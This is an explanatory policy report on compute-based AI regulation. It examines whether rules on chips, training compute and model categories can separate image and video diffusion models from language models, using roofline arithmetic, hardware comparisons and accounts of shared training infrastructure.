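# Compute-based AI policy and the hardware and software shared by image and language models

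## Diffusion models, language models and what compute policy regulates

Generative AI models learn patterns from large collections of examples and then produce new text, images, video or sound. Two families of models produce most of this output today. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text, usually one small piece at a time. Diffusion models, which most image and video generators use, start from random noise and remove it over repeated steps. Both need an enormous amount of arithmetic, which developers call compute. Governments have begun to regulate AI through compute by restricting the sale of the chips that do the arithmetic and by attaching legal duties to models whose training used more than a stated amount.

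The people who wrote those rules mostly had large, general-purpose models in mind. But a legislator worried about faked photographs may want a rule that covers image generators and excludes chatbots, while one worried about automated hacking may want the reverse. Whether a compute-based rule can separate the two kinds of model depends on how much they share, which depends partly on how each one works.

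### How a language model produces text

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (common words, fragments of words or single bytes) and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list. Alibaba's Qwen2 models use 151,643 regular tokens, according to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), and *One Byte, One Token* (2026) gives 248,077 entries for the later Qwen3.8-27B. The model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each entry. In Qwen3.8-27B, the table of embeddings takes up 1.27 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

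The rows for a piece of text then pass through a stack of transformer layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which every token's row takes in a weighted mix of information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each row separately. Qwen2, like most language models, applies a causal mask to the attention step, so a token can draw only on the tokens before it. After the last layer the model computes a probability for every entry in the list. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Written out, the model treats the probability of a whole text as a product of next-token probabilities:

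$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

In autoregressive generation, a language model writes its answer one token at a time. It can read a prompt in parallel because all of the prompt's tokens already exist, but a 500-token answer ordinarily takes about 500 passes through the network. In training, the model also predicts each next token, but in existing text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable.

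### How a diffusion model produces an image

Z-Image, an image generator that Alibaba's Z-Image Team (2025), in *Z-Image*, described in unusual detail, makes a good worked example. In training, the developers take an image in compressed form, $x_1$, and some random noise, $x_0$, and blend them:

$$x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0$$

At $t = 0$ the blend is pure noise and at $t = 1$ it is the finished image. The network receives the blend, the value of $t$ and a caption, and has to predict $x_1 - x_0$, the direction that leads from the noise to the image. After enough examples it can do this for captions that it never met in training. Generation then goes like this:

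1. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into rows of numbers. Z-Image uses Qwen3-4B for this, which the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists as an ordinary language model with 4 billion parameters. Here it writes nothing; the image model only wants its internal representation of the prompt.
2. The software fills a latent with random noise. A latent is a compressed grid of numbers that stands for the picture. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved diffusion from pixels into such a space because it needs far less computation there.
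3. The denoising network, a transformer with 30 layers and 6.15 billion parameters, reads the text and the noisy latent as one sequence and predicts the direction towards an image. The software moves the latent a small step that way and repeats. The base model takes 50 steps, according to *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026).
4. A decoder expands the finished latent into pixels.

Fifty steps take about 100 runs of the network because a common technique for making the picture follow the prompt more closely (classifier-free guidance) compares two predictions at each step, one that uses the prompt and one that ignores it. The developers trained a faster version, Z-Image-Turbo, to imitate the slower model's results in 8 runs. It produces a picture in under a second on a data-centre chip.

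Each pass of a diffusion model revises the whole picture, while each pass of a language model normally adds one token. This difference matters to engineers because it changes the work's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved from memory. It matters less to lawyers, because both methods can be used for images and for text. *Generative AI Beyond LLMs* (Golden, Hsia and colleagues, 2023), a study from Meta and Harvard, sorts image generators into diffusion models and "transformer-based" ones. In the latter group, Google's Parti predicts pieces of an image one after another, much as a language model predicts words, and a decoder then turns the pieces into pixels. The "transformer-based" label no longer separates the two groups well, since Z-Image is a diffusion model whose denoising network is a transformer. Researchers have also tried diffusion on text since at least 2022,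 when *Latent Diffusion for Language Generation* appeared.

A rule for "diffusion models" would therefore miss the image generator Parti and might cover a text generator. Regulators writing a rule for "language models" would have to decide whether it covers Z-Image, an image generator that contains a language model.

### The three layers that both need

The bottom layer is the accelerator, a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia, such as the A100 and H100, though Google designs its own, called TPUs. Image and language models can use the same chips. Golden and colleagues compared Meta's language model LLaMA2 with a set of image and video generators by running them all on the same type of A100. Alibaba trained its image model Z-Image on H800s, which are variants of the H100.

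Developers use a training framework to write a model's code and spread its training over many chips. PyTorch is the best known. Its FSDP tool splits a model's parameters, and the values used to update them, across chips when one chip cannot hold them all. Another tool, torch.compile, translates the model's code into faster instructions for the chip. Alibaba's team used both for its image model, Z-Image. To speed up generation, it used FlashAttention, which computes attention with less memory traffic. Golden and colleagues mention FlashAttention as one of the techniques engineers had used to tune their systems mainly for language models, but image models with attention layers benefit too.

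The top layer is the serving system, which loads a trained model onto accelerators, schedules requests from many users, and returns the outputs. A chatbot's server must handle answers of unknown length, whereas an image server can usually count the denoising steps before it starts, so the software can differ more at this layer than at the bottom one.

### Compute as a quantity and as a stock

The word "compute" has two meanings in policy writing, and rules act on both.

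As a quantity, compute is the number of operations that a task takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication on numbers of the kind that computers use for decimals. A chip's speed has a confusingly similar unit, FLOP/s, or operations per second. The Institute for Law & AI, in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, likens the quantity to the distance that a car travels, which makes FLOP/s the speedometer. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, work an example: an A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second, so in a week at full speed it does

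$$312 \times 10^{12} \times 604{,}800 \approx 1.9 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP}.$$

The European Union's AI Act sets its best-known threshold at $10^{25}$ FLOP of training compute, roughly what a thousand A100s would perform in a year of running nonstop at peak speed. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, so reaching that total takes more chips or more time.

Developers often report chip-hours instead of FLOP. The figure for Z-Image is 314,000 H800 hours, or about $628,000 at $2 an hour. Converting chip-hours to FLOP requires knowing the chip's speed and how fully the developers used it. A threshold on training compute also leaves out the compute used to run the finished model. A single request takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but according to the Institute's article, all the requests to a popular service can together exceed the training total by several orders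 of magnitude.

As a stock, compute is hardware, meaning chips and the clusters companies build from them. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research organisation Epoch AI, adds different chips together by converting them into H100-equivalents. A Google TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses the chips' specifications, and actual performance varies. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. By May, it estimated that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. According to its latest estimate, the capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months.

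*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the largest AI cluster in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips, cost $7 billion in hardware, and needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households use.

### Why policymakers chose compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the case most fully in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compare compute with data and algorithms, the other technical ingredients of AI. Anyone who has a dataset, a published method or a trained model with public parameters can copy it at almost no cost. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object that two companies cannot use at the same time, and whoever holds it can cut a user off.

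Compute is also easy to measure. An inspector can count chips and look up their specifications, and a developer can calculate the FLOP of a training run from the design of the model and the amount of data. Heim and Koessler emphasize the timing of that calculation. Developers budget a large run before they start it because it costs millions, so a regulator can learn the figure before the model exists, whereas test scores come only after training. A cloud company that rents out the chips can also confirm the figure without seeing the model or its data.

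A government that wants to reach most of the world's AI hardware would have to deal with only a few companies, because the supply chain is very narrow and ownership is concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, TSMC of Taiwan manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML made, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market in data-centre GPUs. Nvidia's share of all AI chips is smaller, since that figure leaves out chips that are not GPUs. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google has about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, about three quarters of it on Google's own TPUs. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the stock of compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

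The main objection to compute thresholds is that compute is a poor proxy for danger. Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, concede most of this. More training compute tends to lower a model's error rate, a lower error rate tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk, but each link is imprecise and the imprecision accumulates. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Heim and Koessler therefore propose using a threshold only as a first filter, to select models for closer examination rather than to settle what their developers must do. That seems a fair answer to the objection about size, but it doesn't help distinguish between kinds of model. An operation used to clean up a picture counts the same as one used to choose a word, and every advantage on the list concerns only how much computing somebody does or could do.

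### Where a rule can act

Between the chip factory and the finished picture or paragraph there are five points at which a law can take hold:

- **Chip sale.** A government can require a licence before a company sells accelerators above a certain performance to certain countries or buyers.
- **Data centre.** Authorities can refuse a building its permit or its power supply, or make the owners of large clusters report them.
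- **Training run.** A law can impose duties once training passes a number of FLOP, as the AI Act does at $10^{25}$ with notification, testing and security requirements.
- **Model category.** A law can name a type of model, as the AI Act does with "general-purpose AI models", broadly those that can perform many distinct tasks.
- **Output or use.** A law can require a label on a synthetic photograph, or restrict what an employer may do with an AI system in hiring, whatever model is behind it.

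The order follows the life of a system, and what a regulator can know changes along the way. When Nvidia ships accelerators, the buyer may not have decided what to train on them. Once a system's output circulates online, anyone can see whether it is an image, though perhaps not which model made it or where.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A school might ban phones to stop pupils from messaging each other in class. The ban would be over-inclusive if it also took the phone a diabetic pupil uses to read her glucose sensor, since the rule wasn't meant for her. It would be under-inclusive if a pupil could still send messages from his watch, since the rule was meant to stop him. Both errors would occur because the school cares about an activity but wrote its rule about a device, which a teacher can see from the front of the room.

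This report judges a compute rule by whether it covers nearly all the systems it names and burdens few others. The verdict depends on the rule's purpose as much as its wording. A high training threshold that exempts every small image generator works properly if the aim is to watch the most capable general models, but is close to useless if the aim is to stop faked photographs. Changing the threshold can only help so much because, as Heim and Koessler note, a low one risks covering systems it shouldn't, and a high one risks missing systems it should cover.

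The third part of the test is easy to neglect because a rule can burden people who are not named in it. Most data centres that run AI also run ordinary computing, according to Sastry and colleagues. If a city cut power to such a building to slow down chatbots, it would also slow down the image generators running there, and quite possibly access to a hospital's records.

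## What each kind of model asks of a chip

When an accelerator runs a model, it fetches the model's parameters (also called weights) from memory and does arithmetic with them. The step that takes longer limits the speed. Fetching usually takes longer when a chatbot writes a reply, while arithmetic usually does when an image model generates a picture. This difference is the most promising basis for a hardware rule that treats the two kinds of model differently.

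### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Suppose a task needs $F$ operations and has to move $M$ bytes between the chip's memory and its arithmetic units. A chip with a peak speed of $P$ FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of $W$ bytes per second needs at least

$$T_{\text{arithmetic}} = \frac{F}{P}, \qquad T_{\text{memory}} = \frac{M}{W}.$$

The chip can usually fetch and calculate at the same time, so the task takes about as long as the slower of the two. Arithmetic is the slower one when $F/P > M/W$, or, rearranged, when

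$$\frac{F}{M} > \frac{P}{W}.$$

The left side is the task's arithmetic intensity. Engineers call the right side, which depends only on the chip, the ridge point, or "machine balance" in the training slides of Argonne National Laboratory (2025). A task of intensity $I$ can run no faster than the smaller of $P$ and $I \times W$. A plot of that limit against intensity rises in a straight line and then stays flat at $P$, which is why it is called a "roofline".

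For the H100, NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. The speed carries an asterisk. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook that Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, explains that the listed speed assumes a model with zeros in a regular pattern that the chip can skip, and that the ordinary speed is half as high. So the ridge is

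$$\frac{989 \times 10^{12}}{3.35 \times 10^{12}} \approx 295 \text{ FLOP per byte}.$$

An H100 that does fewer than about 295 operations with each byte it fetches is limited by memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that Nvidia's later Blackwell chips raised computing speed and memory bandwidth (to as much as 8 terabytes per second) by roughly the same proportion, so the threshold stayed about the same for most number formats.

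### One token and one picture

Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes. To write one token for one user, the chip uses each weight it reads for one multiplication and one addition. It therefore does two operations for every two bytes, an intensity of 1 operation per byte. The ridge is nearly 300 times higher.

LLaMA 2-13B's 13 billion parameters take up 26 gigabytes. An H100 needs at least 7.8 milliseconds to read them and only 0.026 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

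In a denoising step for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image, the latent is usually 128 by 128, an eighth of the image's size in each direction. The transformer handles it in patches of two by two, which makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 latent tokens, the count that *SAFE-DiT* (2026) gives for this resolution. They all pass through the network together, so the chip uses each weight 4,096 times per read. That is 8,192 operations for two bytes, or 4,096 FLOP per byte. For a network the size of Z-Image's, with 6.15 billion parameters, the chip would need 3.7 milliseconds to read the weights and about 51 milliseconds to do the computation.

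The 4,096 is a little generous, because it counts only the weights. The chip also has to move the rows of numbers that go into and come out of each layer. For a layer that turns $B$ rows of $D$ numbers into $B$ rows of $F$ numbers, How To Scale Your Model gives the full formula (here $F$ is a width, no longer a count of operations):

$$I = \frac{BDF}{BD + DF + BF}$$

When $B$ is small, the formula gives a value close to $B$, so the figure for a single token still holds. With 4,096 rows, the value is no longer close to $B$. *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that FLUX, a well-known family of image generators, has layers that go from 3,072 numbers to 12,288. For those layers the formula gives 1,536, which is still five times the ridge. The model also processes 512 text tokens with the image, but they change the result little.

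The table uses the simpler count, in which the intensity equals the number of tokens that share one reading of the weights.

| Work | FLOP per byte of weights | Limit on an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a reply for one user | 1 | Memory |
| Writing replies for 64 users together | 64 | Memory |
| Reading a 2,000-token prompt | 2,000 | Arithmetic |
| One denoising step, 1,024-pixel image | 4,096 | Arithmetic |
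| Training, with 16,384 tokens on each chip | 16,384 | Arithmetic |
| One denoising step, 81 frames of 720p video | about 76,000 | Arithmetic |

The video figure comes from a formula in *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2025), the AI company Hugging Face's study of open video generators. By this formula, the main operations of Alibaba's video model Wan2.1 stop being limited by memory bandwidth on an H100 somewhere between 295 and 590 tokens. Even a short clip at moderate resolution has tens of thousands of tokens.

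### Many users on one chip

A busy service computes the next tokens for many users in one pass (a batch), so it reads the weights only once for all of them. With $B$ users the intensity rises to about $B$, and about 295 users generating text at once would bring an H100 to its ridge, at least for the layers that share weight reads this way.

Attention doesn't. So as not to recompute the whole conversation for every new token, the software keeps intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in what engineers call a key-value cache. The weights are common to all users but each conversation has its own cache, so a larger batch brings more to read. When $T$ new tokens attend to $S$ stored ones, How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* puts the intensity at

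$$\frac{ST}{S+T}.$$

In writing, $T$ is 1 and the result is about 1, however many users there are.

The chapter works this through for LLaMA 2-13B with conversations of 8,192 tokens, each of which needs a 6.7-gigabyte cache. Four of these caches take up more memory than the model itself. On eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, a single user could get at most about 200 tokens per second. Sixteen users, the most that fit in memory, could get 788 in total, only about four times as much. With a cache a fifth of the size, which later models achieve by sharing parts of it within the network, 64 users could get 3,757 tokens per second in total. Batching therefore narrows the gap considerably but rarely closes it. *CDLM* (2025) reached a similar result in a simulation of an A100, where ordinary language models stayed well below the ridge even with 128 requests in a batch.

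These are upper bounds. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* also counts the time chips spend exchanging data and the fixed delay in starting each operation. Combining results across the eight GPUs of one Nvidia server takes about 30 microseconds even for a single byte, and a large model must do this many times for each token.

Reading the prompt differs from writing the answer because the prompt's tokens go through the network together, much as the patches of a picture do. Engineers call the reading phase prefill and the writing phase decode. When a lawyer pastes in a 50-page contract and asks whether it has an arbitration clause, most of the chip's work is prefill, which is more like image generation than like chat.

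Training is also usually limited by arithmetic speed rather than memory bandwidth, for both kinds of model. The text already exists, so the developer can process as much of it at once as the chips can hold. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens spread over 128 GPUs, which is 16,384 tokens on each. Four images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels per chip would also come to 16,384 tokens. In a large run, the network between chips can still become the bottleneck.

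Limits on a chip's arithmetic speed and on its memory bandwidth would therefore affect different activities. A rule that capped only arithmetic speed would slow image generation more than chatbots' replies, though it would also slow the training of language models and the reading of long prompts. Nvidia's H20, made for China under American export limits, roughly fits the profile of a chip built to such a rule. A cap on bandwidth would slow replies most, image generation much less, and the training of either kind of model hardly at all. Both caps would affect decode, the stage in which a language model writes its reply, differently from nearly everything else, but they would not separate language models from image models.

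### What Meta and Harvard measured in 2023

Golden and colleagues looked for such differences when most image generators were built quite differently from language models. They timed each type of operation in LLaMA 2 and in seven image and video generators, including Google's Imagen, a version of Stable Diffusion, and one already in production.

The clearest difference between diffusion image generators and language models was convolution, an operation that slides a small filter across a grid and combines each point with its neighbours. Language models don't use it, but the diffusion models of the time did most of their denoising in a U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture in stages and enlarges it again, with convolutions at each stage. After FlashAttention had sped up the attention steps, convolution took up to 44% of the running time in diffusion image generators. Attention took 13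 to 25%, compared with 37 to 45% in LLaMA 2 and the image generators that work like language models.

Golden and colleagues also compared the two families with the phases of a language model. Diffusion resembles prefill because every pass works on the whole picture, while a piece-by-piece generator such as Parti resembles decode. Results with FlashAttention supported this comparison. It sped up the attention step 1.1 to 2.5 times more in diffusion models than in piece-by-piece ones, since it helps most when attention involves large blocks of numbers.

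Their best-known figure is that image generators, especially diffusion models, have up to 100 times the arithmetic intensity of language models. They calculated it by dividing a model's total operations over all of its denoising steps by the model's size, so it differs from the quantity derived above. A model of several billion parameters doesn't fit in the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units, so the chip has to fetch the weights again at each step, but their calculation counts them only once per picture. Doubling the number of steps would therefore double their figure without changing the intensity of each step. Image generators do have higher arithmetic intensity than language models, but the figure of 100 is hard to use.

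They also found that image generators used about 14 times as many GPUs per parameter in training as language models did. Because the image models were roughly a tenth of the size, the two kinds used roughly similar numbers of GPUs. Counting the chips in those data centres would have revealed little about which kind was being trained.

### After the U-Net

Image and video generators now rely less on convolution. They commonly use a diffusion transformer, as *Xema* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes, so the denoising network consists of much the same layers as a language model. Convolution remains mainly in the decoder, which runs only once per request.

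*Kaleido* (Miao, Liu et al., 2026) timed eight video diffusion transformers on two recent Nvidia chips and found that self-attention took 68% of the time. Video is an extreme case because it has many tokens, and the work in attention grows with the square of their number. One of the eight, Tencent's HunyuanVideo, can take more than half an hour on an H100 to produce five seconds of 720p video. *Foresight* (2025) timed Open-Sora, an older design that handles space and time in separate attention steps, on an A100. Attention took 50% of the time, feed-forward layers took 15%, and small operations such as rescaling took 35%. Neither paper's breakdown of the transformer includes convolution.

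Convolution in the decoder can again take up most of a video generator's time when developers cut the number of steps to a few. Delavande and colleagues found that the decoder's share of the work in Wan2.1 was minor at 50 steps. *Where Compute Matters* (2026) timed a three-step version of Wan2.1's successor, Wan2.2-5B. The transformer took 9.5 seconds, and the standard decoder took 14 seconds, or 31 when it processed the video in tiles, as software often does to save memory. But a lighter decoder did the same job in 0.2 seconds, so a developer who wanted to remove this signature could do so by changing the decoder.

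Image and video generators have stayed compute-heavy even as convolution has become less common in them. Miao and colleagues found that arithmetic was the main limit on both chips for every model they tested except Open-Sora, which uses a divided attention that newer models have dropped. Delavande and colleagues predicted Wan2.1's running time from its operation count alone, to within 2% when they varied the number of steps and within about 14% when they varied the resolution. The H100 stayed busy, sustaining about 46% of its peak speed.

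However, this profile depends on how a model generates its output, not on whether the output is images or text. *StreamDiffusionV2* (2025) describes live video diffusion, which generates frames in short batches and keeps a key-value cache of earlier frames. This can leave the chip waiting for memory, just as a chatbot does. Parti-style image generators also leave the chip waiting for memory when they serve few users, and a language model that writes by diffusion can reach the chip's arithmetic limit with a single user.

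Memory needs vary as much among image and video models as between them and language models, so memory capacity is a poor way to tell the workloads apart. Kang and colleagues found that FLUX.2 needs more than 64 gigabytes to make one 1,024-pixel image, nearly all of it for weights. CogVideoX, a much smaller video model, needs about 100 gigabytes for 49 frames at 1080p, more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100. Its weights take 11 gigabytes and its intermediate results take 90. Intermediate results (the key-value cache) also take up a large part of the memory in a long conversation with LLaMA 2-13B.

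### Chips for one kind of work

General-purpose accelerators run all of these workloads, but they run some inefficiently, so companies have been tempted to build narrower chips. If image models ran on one type of chip and language models on another, a rule could target one kind of model by naming its chip. But specialising is risky. The introduction to *How to Scale Your Model* points out that designers have to guess what models will look like when the chip arrives, often two or three years later. Even with its TPUs, which are less flexible than GPUs, Google made a fairly broad bet on matrix multiplication, which both image and language models depend on.

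The American company Groq designed its first chip for decode. The chip has no external memory and keeps the weights in 230 megabytes of on-chip memory. By Groq's specifications, this memory delivers 80 terabytes per second, and the chip's peak is 188 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The ridge is therefore 188/80, or about 2.4 FLOP per byte, compared with 295 for the H100. Little of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle when it generates a single user's reply. But its memory is so small that the weights of LLaMA 2-13B alone would fill 113 chips. On a denoising step, the chip would have a fifth of an H100's arithmetic speed, and the step would make little use of its bandwidth.

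Groq opened a public service on this kind of chip in early 2024. Nvidia licensed the technology in December 2025, and in March 2026 it presented a successor, the Groq 3, to handle decoding alongside its ordinary GPUs. The hardware is not limited to language models. In 2020, Groq demonstrated the original design by classifying photographs with a convolutional network. The term "language chip" describes what customers find the chip good for, and a legal definition would need a firmer criterion.

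Another start-up, Etched, did propose a chip with a hard limit. In June 2024, before it had any to deliver, it announced Sohu, a chip that would run only transformers. Etched said Sohu could not run convolutional networks, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion 2. But it counted Stable Diffusion 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora among the transformers that had made such a chip worth building. A rule for transformer-only chips would therefore separate two versions of the same image generator and group the newer one with ChatGPT.

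Nvidia designed the Rubin CPX both for language models with prompts of up to a million tokens and for video generation. It announced the chip in September 2025, with release planned for the end of 2026. The chip has plenty of arithmetic capacity and 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, the cheaper and slower memory used in graphics cards. This suits both jobs because, in roofline terms, neither needs much memory bandwidth for the amount of arithmetic it does. Tests by Miao and colleagues support this reasoning for video. One of their two chips, the RTX PRO 6000, also uses GDDR7, and nearly all of the video models were limited by arithmetic there too.

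The closest thing to a diffusion-only chip is still a research design. Miao and colleagues propose an accelerator that reuses partial results, instead of recomputing them, by exploiting the similarity between neighbouring patches and successive frames of a video. They report that it runs up to 5.9 times as fast as earlier specialised designs. Neighbouring words in a text have no such similarity, so a language model would gain little from this design. If companies sold such chips in quantity, a regulator could name them in a rule. But the special circuitry adds only 7.9% to the area of an ordinary matrix-multiplying accelerator, so a manufacturer could include it as one feature of a general chip, as GPUs already include circuits for decoding video.

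Regulators who wrote a rule for any specialised chip would also have to account for general-purpose ones. A licence requirement for chips like Groq's would burden the companies that bought them for speed, but every H100 already in a data centre could still run chatbots.

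## Shared training clusters, frameworks and model designs

General-purpose accelerators can run both image and language models, so a rule that separates the two has to be based on some other difference. Video developers have mostly adopted the clusters and software that language-model developers use, and each group has begun to use the other's generation methods. This overlap makes it harder to base the rule on training, which would otherwise be a natural choice because developers must choose their software, model design and data long before anyone can use the model.

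### Movie Gen on Meta's cluster

*Movie Gen* (October 2024) describes how Meta built a video generator with 30 billion parameters that turns a prompt into a clip of up to 16 seconds. Meta trained the model on H100 GPUs in Grand Teton servers, its own AI platform. Each server holds eight GPUs with fast links between them, and network cards connect the servers at 400 gigabits per second. MAST, Meta's general scheduler for training jobs, assigned the machines. The run began on 1,536 GPUs with small still images, grew to 3,072 and then 6,144 when Meta added video, and finished on 4,096.

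The network itself is a close copy of the transformer in Llama 3, Meta's language model. Meta made three changes to each layer:

- It added a second attention step, through which the video takes in the user's prompt.
- It added a way to tell the network how noisy the current version of the video is.
- It removed the causal mask, so that every part of the video can draw on every other part, including later frames.

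Meta kept the rest of Llama 3's design so that its engineers could enlarge the model with techniques they already used for language models. The engineers also found that the Llama 3 layers performed as well as or better than those other researchers had invented for images, and trained more stably. A rule that named this server type or layer design would therefore cover Llama 3 as well as Movie Gen.

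### How thousands of chips share one model

Thirty billion parameters take up 60 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, and training also needs room for the corrections to each parameter and for the optimiser's records (the optimiser is the algorithm that applies the corrections). A single clip is large as well. For a clip of 256 frames at 768 by 768 pixels, Movie Gen's compression shrinks height, width and time by a factor of eight each, and the network then groups the result into patches of two by two. That leaves

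$$\frac{768}{8 \times 2} \times \frac{768}{8 \times 2} \times \frac{256}{8} = 48 \times 48 \times 32 = 73{,}728 \text{ tokens}.$$

Developers spread such a job over many chips in several ways at once, and Meta used four:

- **Data parallelism** gives different examples to different groups of GPUs and combines the corrections they compute. With FSDP, the "fully sharded" version that Alibaba used for Z-Image, each GPU fetches the slices of the model that it doesn't store.
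- **Tensor parallelism** cuts up the grids of weights inside a layer. Several GPUs each do part of one multiplication and then combine their results.
- **Sequence parallelism** divides the tokens among GPUs for steps that treat each token separately, such as rescaling.
- **Context parallelism** divides the tokens for the attention step too. Since tokens there draw on one another, each GPU has to collect some intermediate results, the keys and values, from the others.

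In the stage that used the most compute, Meta combined four-way tensor parallelism with two-way context parallelism. The eight GPUs in each server therefore worked together on one clip, and the 768 servers processed 768 clips at a time.

Language-model developers use these methods too, but the computation they divide up is different. *Movie Gen* lists three differences from models such as Llama 3, including its lack of a causal mask and of grouped-query attention. Without a causal mask, attention takes about twice as long, because the chip can't skip the pairs that link a token to a later one. In grouped-query attention, several attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) share one set of keys and values, which makes the keys and values eight times smaller in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. This also shrinks the cache that a chatbot keeps while writing. Movie Gen keeps no such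 cache, and Meta left the change for later, so training requires sending more data between GPUs.

The third difference is length. Language-model developers do most of their training on shorter texts and lengthen them near the end, whereas Meta spent most of Movie Gen's training compute on the 73,000-token stage. Attention grows with the square of the number of tokens, so this changes where the arithmetic goes. Movie Gen has 48 layers, each 6,144 numbers wide. By the usual approximation, one pass through the network takes, per token,

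$$\underbrace{4 \times 73{,}728 \times 6{,}144 \times 48}_{\text{attention between tokens}} \approx 87 \text{ billion FLOP}, \qquad \underbrace{2 \times 30 \text{ billion}}_{\text{everything else}} = 60 \text{ billion FLOP}.$$

Attention comes to about 60% of the total. If the same network worked on 8,192 tokens, the share would be about 14%.

### Frameworks that engineers built for text

A general framework may process video correctly but still handle it badly. Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how badly in *Arachne*. They found that 99.5% of the sequences in two common text collections had fewer than 8,000 tokens, while their video clips had from about 33,000 to 262,000. They also report that developers split the work differently for the two kinds of model. Language-model developers rely on tensor parallelism and on pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers on different chips,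 because their models have so many parameters. Video developers mostly divide the data and the tokens, although Movie Gen is an exception that uses tensor parallelism.

Training a video model on clips of different lengths can leave GPUs idle. In one training step of Tencent's HunyuanVideo, four groups of four GPUs each received clips of a different length. The group with 13-frame clips finished in 6.0 seconds and then waited 52.6 seconds for the group with 113-frame clips. A method from language-model training, which assigns more GPUs to longer sequences, shortened the step only from 58.6 to 45.2 seconds, because it is designed to reduce communication between chips and the delay here came from arithmetic.

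Yu and colleagues therefore built Arachne, a framework that breaks a training step into small tasks and schedules each one separately. In their own tests, it shortened training steps by up to 65% compared with Megatron-LM, Nvidia's framework for language models, and by up to 59% compared with Microsoft's DeepSpeed. All three frameworks used PyTorch and ran on the same H100s. So if a government somehow kept video developers from using specialised frameworks, they could return to general ones, with training steps taking up to three times as long. That would be expensive, but a large company could still train its model.

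### The same pattern at Google and ByteDance

Google publishes less about its training than Meta did, but it names the hardware and software in short documents called model cards. The *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025), for a video generator, says that TPUs are "specifically designed to handle the massive computations involved in training LLMs" (large language models). The *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025), for an image generator, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for a language model, contain the same sentence.

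The software descriptions match nearly as closely. Google lists JAX, its counterpart to PyTorch, and ML Pathways, which coordinates work across many chips, both for Veo 3 and in the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*. For Imagen 4 it lists only JAX. Google evidently reuses text from card to card, so the match is only weak evidence of how engineers set up any particular run. Still, it would be odd for Google to describe the hardware this way if it kept a separate family of chips for images and video.

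The sharing doesn't depend on American chips either. *ContentV* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a ByteDance team trained a video generator with 8 billion parameters in four weeks on 256 NPUs, which are an alternative to GPUs. Each NPU has 64 gigabytes of memory and a peak speed of 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about a third of an H100's. The team used torch_npu, which lets PyTorch run on these chips, and a communication library called HCCL, both part of Huawei's software for its Ascend accelerators.

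The software closely resembles Meta's, apart from the names. ByteDance used fully sharded data parallelism, divided long clips among chips, and replaced the standard attention code with a faster version written for the NPU. Two helper models, which compress the video and encode the captions, would have taken up memory that the video model needed, so ByteDance moved them to a separate cluster that fed the main one over the network.

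### What only one side needs

Media developers do need some data-preparation tools that language-model developers don't. Meta's data pipeline cut long videos into single shots, discarded those with too much on-screen text, and used motion scores to remove clips in which nothing moved. ByteDance's also checked for watermarks and blur.

But these pipelines also contain language models. Video generators learn from captioned clips, and most videos have no useful caption, so developers use models to write captions. Meta used two versions of a Llama 3 model that accepts video input to caption every training clip, in about 100 words on average. Lin and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, choosing the 7-billion-parameter version for most clips and the 72-billion-parameter version for the best clips. Google used Gemini to caption the data for Veo 3 and Imagen 4. A restriction on large language models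 would therefore also burden developers of image and video generators, even if it didn't mention images or video.

Another part specific to image and video models is the autoencoder, which turns pictures into latents and back. A language model only needs a tokenizer, whereas a video autoencoder is a neural network with convolutions over space and time. Meta's first version left spots in the finished videos, apparently because it stored important information in a few extreme values. Meta fixed this by penalizing values far from the average.

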